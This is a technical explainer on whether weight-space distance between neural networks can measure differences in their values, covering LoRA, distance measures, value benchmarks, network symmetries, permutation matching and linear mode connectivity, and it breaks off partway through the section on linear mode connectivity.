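# Parameter-space distance between neural networks as a measure of difference in values

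## Weights, distances and what is meant by a model's values

Parameter-space distance measures how far apart the weights of two neural networks are. Weights, or parameters, are the adjustable numbers a network uses to compute its outputs. If two networks have the same layout, one can subtract one network's list of weights from the other's, and the length of the resulting vector is the distance. Calculating it takes little computation and no test questions. Researchers use it to describe how much a round of training changed a model. Some arguments in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, depend on the stronger assumption that it can stand in for the difference between two systems' values.

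People want such a measure mainly for arguments about chains of AI models, in which each model is a modified version of the last or helps to train the next. If successive models are close together in parameter space, and closeness limits how far their values can differ, then errors in values should stay small from one model to the next, or even shrink, as they would under a contraction (a map that multiplies the distance between any two points by at most a fixed factor below one).

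### From weights to outputs

The basic unit of a network multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products. With weights 2 and −1 and inputs 3 and 1, the sum is 5. Raising the first weight to 2.1 changes the sum to 5.3. A layer consists of many such units with the same inputs, so its weights form a matrix $W$, and the layer turns an input list $x$ into $Wx$. A simple nonlinear step follows, such as replacing every negative number with zero, and the result goes to the next layer. The number of layers, their sizes and their connections make up the architecture. Once a developer has chosen an architecture, the weights determine what the network computes. They "collectively encode a function that maps inputs to outputs", as Benjamin, Rolnick and Kording (2018) put it in *Measuring and Regularizing Networks in Function Space*.

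A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. It writes by drawing one token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and running again. Everything it recommends, refuses or does is produced this way, so two copies with the same weights have the same dispositions, though random sampling can still make them write different sentences.

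Training usually starts from random weights and repeatedly nudges them in the direction that lowers the loss, an error score measured on some data. Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next token across a huge general collection of text. The resulting model is called a base model. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, more specific dataset. Developers use it to turn a base model into an assistant, typically with example answers first, then with pairs of better and worse answers, and often with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some point during training.

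Full fine-tuning takes the pretrained weights $\Phi_0$ to $\Phi_0 + \Delta\Phi$, and the weight update $\Delta\Phi$ has as many entries as $\Phi_0$ itself. For GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, that means 175 billion numbers for every fine-tuned version. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a pretrained matrix $W_0$ untouched and writes its update as the product of two thin matrices:

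$$W = W_0 + BA$$

If $W_0$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, then $B$ is $d \times r$ and $A$ is $r \times k$, where the rank $r$ is small. $B$ is initialized to zero, so training starts from exactly the pretrained weights. A 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, a size used in GPT-3, contains about 151 million numbers, while $B$ and $A$ at rank 4 contain 98,304 in total. Adapting only two types of matrix at rank 4 shrank the saved file for a GPT-3 variant from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

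An update stored in a file 10,000 times smaller can still change the weights by just as much, because the rank limits how many independent directions the update has but not its length. For example, doubling every entry of $B$ doubles the update without adding any numbers to the file. Adding $BA$ to $W_0$ gives a matrix of the original shape, so a LoRA-tuned model, a fully fine-tuned one and their common base are three points in the same weight space, where each point is one full setting of an architecture's weights.

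### Measuring the distance between two checkpoints

Write the weights of two models with the same architecture as two lists, $a$ and $b$, of $n$ numbers each. The Euclidean distance between them is the distance of school geometry, extended to $n$ dimensions:

$$\|a-b\| = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} (a_i - b_i)^2}$$

Relative distance divides the distance between the two models by the length of the starting model's weights, $\|b-a\|/\|a\|$. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of models for Earth observation, applies the same ratio to single matrices. Cosine similarity, $a \cdot b / (\|a\|\,\|b\|)$, compares only direction. It is 1 when two lists of weights point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Here are some examples for a toy model with two weights, starting from (3, 4), which has length 5.

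| Second model | Euclidean distance | Relative distance | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.4, 3.7) | 0.5 | 10% | 0.995 |
| (6, 8) | 5 | 100% | 1 |
| (−4, 3) | 7.07 | 141% | 0 |

Doubling every weight moves a model by a distance equal to the length of its original weight vector, but leaves the cosine similarity between the old and new weights at 1. A cosine near 1 is also weaker evidence that two models are close than it seems, because an update a tenth as long as the weight vector and at right angles to it lowers the cosine by only 0.005.

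A layerwise norm is the length of the update within one layer. If one layer's weights change by (0.3, 0.4) and another's by (0, 1.2), the layerwise norms are 0.5 and 1.2, and the whole update has length 1.3, the square root of 0.5² + 1.2². *NormTune* (2026) instead adds up the absolute changes in each layer, which would give 0.7 and 1.2 here. By this measure, LoRA and two related methods at rank 256 changed the weights much less than full fine-tuning did, especially in the early layers. A single total for the whole model would not have shown where the difference was largest.

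*Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports distances between real language models. In seven pairs of a base model and its assistant version, with up to 8 billion weights, the update was 1 to 13% as long as the original weights, and the cosine between the original and updated weights was 0.99 or more. Models that their developers had trained much further on code or mathematics had moved about as far as their weights were long, with cosines of 0.20 to 0.60. One pair, from the open OLMo 2 family, had a cosine of 0.00 because the fine-tuned model did not descend from the main release of its supposed base model. An intermediate checkpoint that appeared to be its ancestor gave 0.995. Perpendicular lists of equal length are always 141% of that length apart, as (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are. The distance between two unrelated networks of similar length is therefore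 nearly fixed in advance, regardless of how either network behaves.

Developers usually release weights in bf16, a format that keeps 8 significant bits, so rounding can erase a very small change. In Altaf's first training runs, which stored the weights in bf16 throughout, 77 to 98% of the weights never changed. The last two training stages of OLMo 2 changed the weights by less than half a percent, and 39% and 52% of the entries in those updates are exactly zero. When an update is that small, rounding may account for a good part of the measured distance.

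Mathematicians call a distance function $d$ a metric if it meets four conditions for all points $x$, $y$ and $z$:

- $d(x,x) = 0$
- $d(x,y) > 0$ whenever $x$ and $y$ are different points
- $d(x,y) = d(y,x)$
- $d(x,z) \le d(x,y) + d(y,z)$, the triangle inequality: a detour is never shorter than the direct route

Euclidean distance between weights meets all the requirements of a metric. Relative distance does not, because it isn't symmetric: the distance from (3, 4) to (6, 8) is 100%, but the distance back is 50%. A pseudometric meets the same requirements as a metric, except that it allows different points to be at distance zero. For example, if the distance between two models is the gap between the percentages of harmful requests they refuse, two models that both refuse 90% are at distance zero, however much their weights differ. The same can happen with richer comparisons of behaviour, such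 as the one Benjamin and colleagues use, which is the square root of the average squared difference between two networks' outputs over a sample of inputs. (KL divergence, an alternative that compares output probabilities, is not even a pseudometric, because it isn't symmetric.) Using weight distance to measure differences in values therefore means using a metric on weights in place of a pseudometric on behaviour.

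### Values, and how researchers measure them

In this report, a model's values are the stable dispositions that determine what it favours, recommends and does across situations, including rare ones. This definition applies whether or not a model has feelings or wants anything. No existing test can fully measure values defined this way.

In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied the values that models express in ordinary use, defining values as the normative considerations that shape a response. From 700,000 conversations with Anthropic's Claude models, they kept the 308,210 that called for judgement more than fact and used a Claude model to label the values expressed. They found 3,307 distinct values, of which the most common were helpfulness (23.4% of conversations) and professionalism (22.9%). Many depended on the context. For instance, "healthy boundaries" came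 up disproportionately when people asked for relationship advice. Such counts therefore depend on both a model's dispositions and what its users ask about.

Giving every model the same hard choices removes that problem. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other. In one, a user wants a paragraph for the board promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will cut IT costs by half. A language model graded the answers of twelve leading models from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it), and the answers diverged substantially on more than 70,000 requests. Scores like these form a profile of each model, and the gap between two profiles is a workable measure of how much the models' values differ.

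Asking a model what it values is easier but less dependable. Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which show in their choices, and *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) ranked 16 values for each of 24 models, once from abstract questions and once from choices in dilemmas. For one large Llama model, the correlation between the two rankings rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the abstract questions allowed "equal preference" or "depends" as an answer. When the dilemmas allowed those answers too, the correlation dropped to around zero or below for many models. A good part of the measured gap between stated and revealed preferences therefore comes from which answers the questions allow.

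A language model's choices seem to be better evidence of its values than the reasons it gives for them. Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, had language models choose between two options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety and other attributes, and name the attribute that mattered most. A simple statistical model, fitted to each language model's earlier choices, predicted its new ones 80% of the time. The attribute that the language model named matched the one that the statistical model identified only 61% of the time. Even so, the choices are evidence only about the dilemmas that researchers wrote.

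Differences that appear only in rare situations are the hardest to detect. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day. If one query in 100,000 triggers a behaviour, a test of 1,000 random queries has a 99% chance of missing it, but a billion queries would produce it about 10,000 times. Two models can therefore agree on an entire test and still differ in a disposition that shows up this rarely.

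A common shortcut for measuring a model's values is its refusal rate on harmful requests or its score on a safety benchmark. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, audited HELM Safety, a suite of such benchmarks. Four of its datasets plausibly target refusal. Average pass rates on three of them were 92 to 94%, which leaves little room to tell models apart. Scores on the fourth, HarmBench, varied more between models but did not seem to reflect a single trait. The best statistical model with a single refusal ability predicted held-out results worse (an error of 0.322) than one with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text (0.258). Two models with the same score may therefore refuse quite different requests, and the score does not measure what they recommend in response to harmless ones.

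Checking weight distance against a score like this therefore tests both measures at once. If two models with distant weights both score 94%, their values may be alike, or the benchmark may have too few hard questions to show a difference.

### Four tests for weight distance

Let $D(A,B)$ be the weight distance between models $A$ and $B$, and $V(A,B)$ the difference in their values by the best available measure. To serve as a measure of difference in values, $D$ would have to pass four tests.

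1. *Models with the same values lie close together.* When $V(A,B)$ is near zero, $D(A,B)$ should be small. Otherwise a large distance is no sign that values have changed.
2. *Close models have similar values, with a usable bound on the difference.* There should be a constant $K$ such that $V(A,B) \le K \cdot D(A,B)$. Suppose $V$ runs from 0 to 100 and $D$ is relative distance. With $K = 200$, an update of 5% could shift values by at most 10 points. With $K = 5{,}000$ the limit would be 250 points, on a scale that ends at 100, and the bound would rule out nothing.
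3. *Greater distance means greater difference.* If $C$ lies farther from $A$ than $B$ does, $C$'s values should differ more from $A$'s. A tendency that holds on average may be enough for describing many training runs, but it gives no assurance about one particular model.
4. *The distance exists for every pair that one needs to compare.*

The hope that small updates keep errors in values small depends mainly on the bound. Some constant $K$ is easy to find if $V$ compares output probabilities on a fixed list of inputs and the weights stay within a limited region, because the outputs of standard networks cannot change infinitely fast in such a region. The dispute is over the size of $K$ and over inputs that are not on the list.

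Whether a distance between two models exists depends on how they are related. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) sorts pairs of models into those with independent origins, those from the same series that differ mainly in size, and those fine-tuned from a shared base. Two models fine-tuned from a shared base normally have lists of weights that match entry for entry. The Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights have lists of different lengths, so one cannot be subtracted from the other. Developers often change the size or architecture from one generation to the next, so an argument about successors will often require a distance that does not exist.

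## Rescaled and reordered copies: identical behaviour at a large distance

A symmetry is a change to a network's weights that leaves its output the same on every input. Standard architectures have an enormous number of symmetries, so every trained network has copies that behave identically, many of them far away in weight space. A network with four weights can show how this happens.

### Two symmetries of a four-weight network

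Take a network with one input $x$, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies $x$ by its input weight and then applies ReLU (short for rectified linear unit), the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. The output adds up the two results after multiplying each by an output weight. With input weights 1 and 2 and output weights 3 and 4, the network computes

$$f(x) = 3\max(0, x) + 4\max(0, 2x)$$

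For positive $x$ this is $3x + 8x = 11x$, and for negative $x$ it is 0. The network is the point (1, 2, 3, 4) in weight space, with the input weights listed first.

The order of the terms in a sum doesn't matter, so swapping the two units gives the same function. The weights become (2, 1, 4, 3). Each of the four has changed by 1, so the distance is $\sqrt{4} = 2$. The same thing works for a layer of any width. Write the network as $W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$, where $\sigma$ applies ReLU or some other function to each entry separately, and let $P$ be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a list. Reordering before $\sigma$ has the same effect as reordering after it, and $P^\top$ undoes $P$, so

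$$(W_2P^\top)\,\sigma(PW_1x) = W_2P^\top P\,\sigma(W_1x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1x)$$

ReLU allows another kind of change, because $\max(0, \alpha z) = \alpha\max(0, z)$ for every positive number $\alpha$. If we multiply the first unit's input weight by 100 and divide its output weight by 100, its contribution becomes $0.03\max(0, 100x)$, which still equals $3\max(0, x)$. The weights are now (100, 2, 0.03, 4), at a distance of about 99 from the original. Any other positive factor also works, so there are infinitely many rescaled copies, and there is no limit to how far away they can be.

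| Change | New weights | Distance from (1, 2, 3, 4) | Output at $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the units | (2, 1, 4, 3) | 2 | 11 |
| Rescale the first unit by 100 | (100, 2, 0.03, 4) | 99.04 | 11 |
| Lower the first output weight by 1 | (1, 2, 2, 4) | 1 | 10 |

If the output determined how strongly a system favoured some option, only the shortest of the three moves would have changed what the system favours. Weight distance therefore fails the test that models with the same values lie close together, because the network at distance 99 would have the same values as the original. It also fails the test that greater distance means greater difference, because the only network with different values would be the one at distance 1.

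The copies satisfy the bound $V \le K \cdot D$ because their difference $V$ is zero, but rescaling changes how large $K$ must be. In the original network, lowering the first output weight by 0.01 lowers the output at $x = 1$ by 0.01. In the rescaled copy, that weight multiplies a hidden value of 100, so the same change lowers the output by 1. The copy therefore needs a $K$ 100 times as large. Since the factor $\alpha$ can be arbitrarily large, no single $K$ works for the whole of weight space.

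### Rescaling and flat minima

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) used this property of ReLU to challenge a popular hypothesis about why trained networks do well on new data. Training ends near a minimum of the loss, and the hypothesis is that a network generalizes better if that minimum is flat, meaning that the loss stays low when the weights move a little. Flatness therefore depends on distance in weight space, so rescaling a network can change how flat its minimum is without changing the network's behaviour.

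Dinh and colleagues proved that two common measures of flatness fail for networks with one hidden ReLU layer. The first is the volume of the connected region around the minimum in which the loss stays nearly constant. This volume is infinite for every minimum they consider, because the region extends without limit along the line of rescaled copies. The second is the curvature of the loss. Multiplying the input weights by $\alpha$ and dividing the output weights by $\alpha$ multiplies the curvature with respect to the output weights by $\alpha^2$, so a factor of 100 makes the minimum 10,000 times as sharp in those directions. Every network at a minimum with nonzero curvature therefore has a rescaled copy that behaves identically but sits at an arbitrarily sharp minimum. Dinh and colleagues wrote that researchers taking a step in weight space are "not interested in the parameters per se" but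 in the mapping from inputs to outputs. Others have since looked for measures that rescaling can't alter, as in *A Reparameterization-Invariant Flatness Measure for Deep Neural Networks* (2019).

The proof shows that such copies exist, but not that training ever reaches them, and permutations and rescalings differ in this respect. Random initialization draws the weights of all units in a layer from the same distribution, so chance determines which unit ends up with which role. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) points out that only the random seed determines which of the reordered versions a training run reaches. Two independent runs will practically never produce the same order.

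Extreme rescalings are much less likely to arise by accident. If training uses very small gradient-descent steps, the squared length of a ReLU unit's input weights minus that of its output weights stays constant, so a unit that starts balanced stays balanced. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the equivalent law for the two factors of a LoRA update. The law is only approximate for real step sizes, and it doesn't cover Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models. Still, a copy like (100, 2, 0.03, 4) normally exists because somebody edited the weights.

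Rescaling leaves a network's current behaviour unchanged but can affect how it responds to further training. When a small gradient step raises the output at $x = 1$, the increase is proportional to the sum of the squared gradients. That sum is $9 + 16 + 1 + 4 = 30$ for (1, 2, 3, 4) and about 10,020 for the rescaled copy, so the same learning rate changes the copy's output about 334 times as much. Permuted copies trained on the same data remain permuted copies of each other. Rescaled copies have the same values now, in the sense of the same dispositions, but one round of fine-tuning could make those dispositions differ.

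### Symmetries of a transformer

The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, has all of these symmetries in some form and several more. For each token, it keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which starts as an encoding of the token. Every layer reads from the stream and adds its results back to it. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token separately and has the same two-matrix shape as the toy network.

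*Feed-forward units.* The units of a feed-forward part can appear in any order, and *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) notes that each layer's order is independent of the others. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, trained small versions of GPT-2, OpenAI's open language model of 2019, with six layers of 2,048 units each. One layer has $2048!$ possible orders, and the whole model has

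$$(2048!)^6 \approx 10^{35{,}365}$$

Ainsworth and colleagues give $10^{55{,}109}$ as the number of ways to reorder the units of ResNet50, a standard image classifier, without changing its behaviour. For comparison, they cite an upper estimate of $10^{82}$ atoms in the observable universe.

*Attention heads.* An attention layer consists of several heads working side by side. To decide how much one token should draw on another, a head computes a query from the first and a key from the second and multiplies them together. If $X$ holds the tokens' lists as rows, the scores are $XW_Q(XW_K)^\top = XW_QW_K^\top X^\top$, up to a fixed scaling. Only the product $W_QW_K^\top$ matters. One can multiply $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix $M$ and cancel it in $W_K$:

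$$(W_QM)(W_KM^{-\top})^\top = W_QMM^{-1}W_K^\top = W_QW_K^\top$$

The matrices that carry information out of the head, $W_V$ and $W_O$, have the same freedom, since the head uses only their product. In the GPT-2-style model each head is 64 numbers wide, so each such $M$ has 4,096 adjustable entries. With two of these matrices in each of 48 heads, the weights can move in 393,216 independent directions without changing the model's behaviour. The heads within a layer can also be reordered.

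Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, note that positional encodings such as RoPE restrict the choice of $M$. RoPE rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on the tokens' positions, and $M$ has to be compatible with all those rotations. RoPE does not reduce the freedom in $W_V$ and $W_O$.

*The residual stream.* Many transformers apply RMSNorm before each part of a layer. It divides a token's list of numbers by its root mean square, which fixes the list's length. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so rotating the stream before RMSNorm is the same as rotating it afterwards. Let $G$ be a rotation or reflection. If every matrix that writes to the stream applies $G$ to its output, and every matrix that reads from the stream undoes $G$ first, the computations between reading and writing don't change. *Signed-Permutation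 Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) follows this through a whole model layer by layer: if the stream entering a layer is $HG$ instead of $H$, the stream leaving it is also multiplied by $G$. The output matrix $W$ becomes $WG$, so the next-token scores are $HG(WG)^\top = HGG^\top W^\top = HW^\top$, as before.

In practice RMSNorm also has a learned multiplier for each position in the list, and a general rotation would mix those positions. Li and Shen therefore first multiply these multipliers into the matrices that follow, which also changes the weights without affecting behaviour. They do much the same for LayerNorm, an older method similar to RMSNorm. A change of overall scale is also possible, because RMSNorm divides it out.

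*Gated layers.* Smooth activation functions such as GELU and SiLU have mostly replaced ReLU in language models, and they don't satisfy $\sigma(\alpha z) = \alpha\sigma(z)$. That would rule out rescaling, except that many recent models use gated feed-forward layers:

$$\big(\phi(XW_{\text{gate}}) \odot XW_{\text{up}}\big)\,W_{\text{down}}$$

The symbol $\odot$ denotes multiplication of matching entries. No activation function is applied to $XW_{\text{up}}$, so multiplying a column of $W_{\text{up}}$ by 100 and dividing the corresponding row of $W_{\text{down}}$ by 100 leaves the output unchanged, as in the toy network. Li and Shen show that this holds for any nonzero factor, including negative ones.

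Theus and colleagues sort these symmetries into four classes, from the most restrictive to the most general.

| Class | What its maps do | Components that allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reorder units | GELU, sigmoid, softmax, tanh |
| Semi-permutation | Also split a unit into weighted parts | ReLU, LayerNorm, multi-head attention |
| Orthogonal | Rotate or reflect, keeping every length | RMSNorm |
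| Invertible | Make any linear change that can be undone | Linear layers, including the products inside attention heads |

A unit can be split in two because $\max(0, x) = \max(0, 0.4x) + \max(0, 0.6x)$. The toy network's first unit, with input weight 1 and output weight 3, can become two units with input weights 0.4 and 0.6 and output weights of 3 each. The function is the same, but the network now has six weights instead of four, so its distance from the original isn't defined. The test that the distance exists for every pair can therefore fail even for two networks that compute the same function. Theus and colleagues partly fix this for transformers. They use a rectangular version of the rotation to place a model with a narrow residual stream inside a wider one without changing the narrow model's function, and they used this to align image models with residual streams 256 and 512 numbers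 wide.

The list of classes is incomplete. Rescaling, which is invertible but doesn't preserve lengths, has no row of its own. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many other symmetries. For example, adding the same list of numbers to every row of a model's final output matrix changes the scores of all tokens by the same amount, and the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, cancels the change.

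Moving every unit in a layer to another unit's place changes the layer's weights by about 141% of their length, if the units' weight vectors have similar lengths and are close to perpendicular, as unrelated weight vectors usually are. A random rotation of the residual stream does the same to every matrix that reads from it or writes to it. A thoroughly shuffled and rotated copy of a model would be about as far from the original as an unrelated network, but would give exactly the same answer to every prompt.

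Two LoRA adapters can also have quite different files and make exactly the same change to a model. The update is the product $BA$, and Li and colleagues point out that for any invertible $g$, the pair $(Bg^{-1}, gA)$ gives the same update as $(B, A)$. Anyone comparing adapters should therefore multiply the factors out first.

### Taking the smallest distance over all copies

An obvious repair is to ignore where a network happens to lie among its copies. Instead of subtracting the weights as they stand, one searches through the symmetric copies of one network for the copy closest to the other:

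$$d_{\min}(a, b) = \min_g \|a - g(b)\|$$

Here $g$ runs over the chosen symmetries. Researchers call the search over $g$ matching or alignment. Navon, Shamsian and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Deep Weight Space Alignment*, suggest using the resulting distance to cluster and visualize networks. *DeepWeightFlow* (2026) matches each network to a reference model to put it in a standard order before training a generator of new weights.

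The repair works for permutations. In the toy example, it puts the swapped network (2, 1, 4, 3) at distance 0 from the original. The network that really differs, (1, 2, 2, 4), stays at distance 1, because swapping its units would increase the distance to about 2.6.

The reason is that permutations preserve distance: if one reorders two networks in the same way, they stay exactly as far apart, so $\|g(a) - g(b)\| = \|a - b\|$. Rotations of the residual stream have this property too, once the RMSNorm multipliers are out of the way. It follows that $d_{\min}(a, b) = d_{\min}(b, a)$, since moving $b$ towards $a$ by $g$ leaves the same gap as moving $a$ towards $b$ by the inverse of $g$. For the triangle inequality, let $g$ bring $b$ as close as possible to $a$, and let $h$ bring $c$ as close as possible to $b$. Then $g(h(c))$ is a copy of $c$, and

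$$\|a - g(h(c))\| \le \|a - g(b)\| + \|g(b) - g(h(c))\| = d_{\min}(a,b) + d_{\min}(b,c)$$

The equality holds only because $g$ preserves distance. The closest copy of $c$ is at least as close to $a$ as this one, so the triangle inequality holds. The result is a pseudometric on weights in which a network is at distance zero from its copies, which is the right form for comparing behaviour.

### Why rescaling defeats the repair

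Rescaling doesn't preserve distance, and the repair collapses. Let a network multiply its input by two weights in turn, so that only their product matters. The weights $(c, 1/c)$ have product 1 and compute $x$, whatever the value of $c$. The weights $(c, 2/c)$ have product 2 and compute $2x$. The distance between them is $1/c$. At $c = 1$ that is 1, at $c = 100$ it is 0.01, and as $c$ grows it approaches zero. Drawn in a plane, the weight settings for each function form a hyperbola, and the two hyperbolas get closer and closer without ever meeting. (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, plot the version with three weights, where a constant product gives a surface in four separate pieces.)

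Searching over copies of both networks therefore gives a distance of zero between different functions, even opposite ones. For example, $(c, 1/c)$ and $(c, -1/c)$ compute $x$ and $-x$, but are only $2/c$ apart, which approaches zero as $c$ grows. Fixing one network doesn't help, because the distance then depends on which copy is fixed. The nearest network with product 2 is about 0.59 away from (1, 1) but 0.01 away from (100, 0.01).

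The same problem arises in larger networks. When fine-tuning changes only the matrices $W_{\text{down}}$ in a model's gated layers, we can multiply $W_{\text{up}}$ by $c$ and divide $W_{\text{down}}$ by $c$ in both versions. The two versions still agree on $W_{\text{up}}$, but the difference between their $W_{\text{down}}$ matrices shrinks by a factor of $c$. A large enough $c$ makes this difference as small as we like, whatever the fine-tuning did to the model's values. The repaired distance therefore puts different models at distance zero, so no $K$ can bound the difference in their values.

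One solution is to pick a standard copy of each network before measuring the distance. A natural choice is the balanced copy, whose input and output weights have the same length. It also has the shortest weight vector, so weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, favours it. For weight products of 1 and 2, the balanced copies are (1, 1) and $(\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$, which are about 0.59 apart.

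That figure depends on a convention. One could just as well fix the first weight at 1, which gives (1, 1) and (1, 2) and a distance of 1. The choice of convention can also change which of two distances is larger. Between balanced copies, the distance from product 1 to product 2 is 0.59 and the distance from 16 to 18 is 0.34. With the first weight fixed at 1, these distances are 1 and 2. A claim that one model has moved farther than another may therefore reflect only the convention.

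For attention heads and LoRA adapters, it is neater to compare the products of the weight matrices instead of the individual matrices. Theus and colleagues represent each head by $W_QW_K^\top$ and $W_VW_O$, which no invertible map inside the head can alter. Fisher-weighted distance instead weights each direction in parameter space by its effect on the model's outputs.

### Finding the closest copy

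The collapse doesn't occur with permutations, but there are too many orders to try, $10^{35{,}365}$ of them. With a single hidden layer, trying them all is unnecessary. The task is to pair each unit in one network with a unit in the other so that the sum of the squared distances between paired units' weights is as small as possible. This is a linear assignment problem, and fast exact algorithms for it have existed for decades.

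A second hidden layer makes the problem much harder. The matrix between the two hidden layers has a row for each unit in the later layer and a column for each unit in the earlier one, so reordering the units in either layer changes it. The best partner for a unit in one layer therefore depends on the pairings in the other. Ainsworth and colleagues proved that finding the best permutations is NP-hard for networks with two or more hidden layers, so no algorithm can solve every case efficiently unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

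Ainsworth and colleagues' proof starts from the quadratic assignment problem, a classic hard problem. A planner has to assign factories to sites so as to minimize a total, which is the traffic between every two factories times the distance between their sites, summed over all pairs. The best site for one factory therefore depends on where the others go. To turn any such problem into a matching problem, the proof treats the traffic and distance tables as matrices, adds a large multiple of the identity matrix to one and subtracts it from the other. This forces the best row order and the best column order to be the same, and what is left to minimize is the planner's total. A fast method for matching networks would therefore also solve the quadratic assignment problem quickly.

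Hardness in the worst case leaves room for methods that usually do well, and *Git Re-Basin* contains three:

- *Activation matching* runs both networks on the same data and pairs units that respond alike. Each layer is then a separate linear assignment problem.
- *Weight matching* uses no data. It holds the order of every layer but one fixed, finds the best order for that layer, and moves on to another, until no layer can improve.
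- *The straight-through estimator* trains the permutation directly, by lowering the loss of the average of the two networks. It gave the best results and took by far the most computation.

Weight matching took 3 seconds for a small network and 33 seconds for a ResNet50. It always stops, because every change it makes brings the networks closer and the units can be ordered in only finitely many ways. However, it may stop at an arrangement that could be improved only by changing several layers at once. In a handful of trials, Ainsworth and colleagues shuffled a network at random and matched it to the original. The algorithm recovered the exact permutation in three or four passes over the layers, so detecting a plain shuffled copy seems to be easy in practice.

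Independently trained networks are harder to match because no exact matching exists. Navon and colleagues trained a neural network, Deep-Align, to predict good matchings, partly from examples made by shuffling networks and adding noise. They judged each method by how much the loss rose along the straight line between two matched image classifiers. For VGG16 classifiers, it rose by 1.13 without matching, by 2.07 after weight matching, and by 0.31 after Deep-Align with a further round of optimization. The methods evidently find quite different permutations.

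An imperfect search can only overestimate the smallest distance, so any published distance after matching is an upper limit on it. The proof of the triangle inequality also assumed the true minimum, so approximate distances may violate the inequality.

For transformers, the search must cover several kinds of symmetry together. Theus and colleagues compute the best rotation of the residual stream with a standard formula, then match heads by comparing their products, and then match feed-forward units. An optional training step refines the result to lower the loss between the two models. This step mainly changed the rotation and left the permutations essentially unchanged, so Li and Shen kept the permutations fixed. They adjusted both models and applied the method to language models with up to 7 billion weights. These methods aim for a low loss between the models rather than the smallest distance,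 so the copies they find may not be the closest.

### The distance that remains

If symmetries were the main reason similar networks lie far apart, matching should bring them close together. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, 2024) measured how much closer permutation matching brings pairs of image classifiers trained independently on the same data.

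| Data and network | Distance before matching | Distance after matching | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST, simple network | 121.9 | 100.0 | 17.9% |
| MNIST, simple network | 81.2 | 64.8 | 20.3% |

Matching leaves at least four-fifths of the distance in every case, to within a fraction of a percent, although the networks had learned the same task from the same data. The search may have missed better permutations, but the ones it found were good enough for low-loss paths to appear between the matched networks. Ito and colleagues explain this by noting that a weight matrix amplifies some directions strongly and others weakly. Matching mainly aligned the strong directions, which largely determine a layer's output. The amplification strengths were almost the same in independently trained networks,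 and no permutation could have changed them. Much of the remaining distance would then lie in directions that contribute little to the output.

Some networks behave alike even though no permutation turns one into the other. Ainsworth and colleagues construct two small networks that classify points in a square by whether $x_1 < 0$ and $x_2 > 0$. One deals with $x_2$ in its first layer and $x_1$ in its second, and the other does the reverse. Working through their weights shows that the two give the same output at every point of the square. Their weight vectors are 2.8 long and 4.5 apart, and the best permutation reduces the distance only to 2. Models with the same behaviour can therefore be far apart even when the distance is minimised over permutations.

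These two networks agree only on the square from which their data come. At the point (3, 1), well outside it, one outputs −1 and the other −3, although both numbers are negative and so give the same classification. This kind of partial equivalence is probably common. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, studied networks whose designers had removed the exact symmetries, for instance by fixing some weights at random values. They found that large families of nearly equivalent networks can remain, because real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. If neighbouring pixels almost always match, for example, a unit that can't take input from one pixel can take it from the neighbour and compute nearly the same thing. The networks would give different outputs for an image in which the two pixels differ, but the training data may contain hardly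 any such images.

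## Linear mode connectivity: what an easy straight path between two networks shows

Even after matching, independently trained image classifiers lie far apart, yet the weight settings on the straight line between them often work well too. What lies between two networks might therefore reveal more about them than how far apart they are. Two trained networks have linear mode connectivity if the loss stays low all the way along that line. ("Mode" here means a minimum of the loss that training has found.)

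### The straight path and the loss barrier

The points on the line between weight settings $a$ and $b$ are

$$\theta_t = (1-t)\,a + t\,b, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

At $t = 0.5$, every weight is the average of the two networks' weights. The loss barrier is the largest amount by which the loss $L$ exceeds an even transition from one end to the other:

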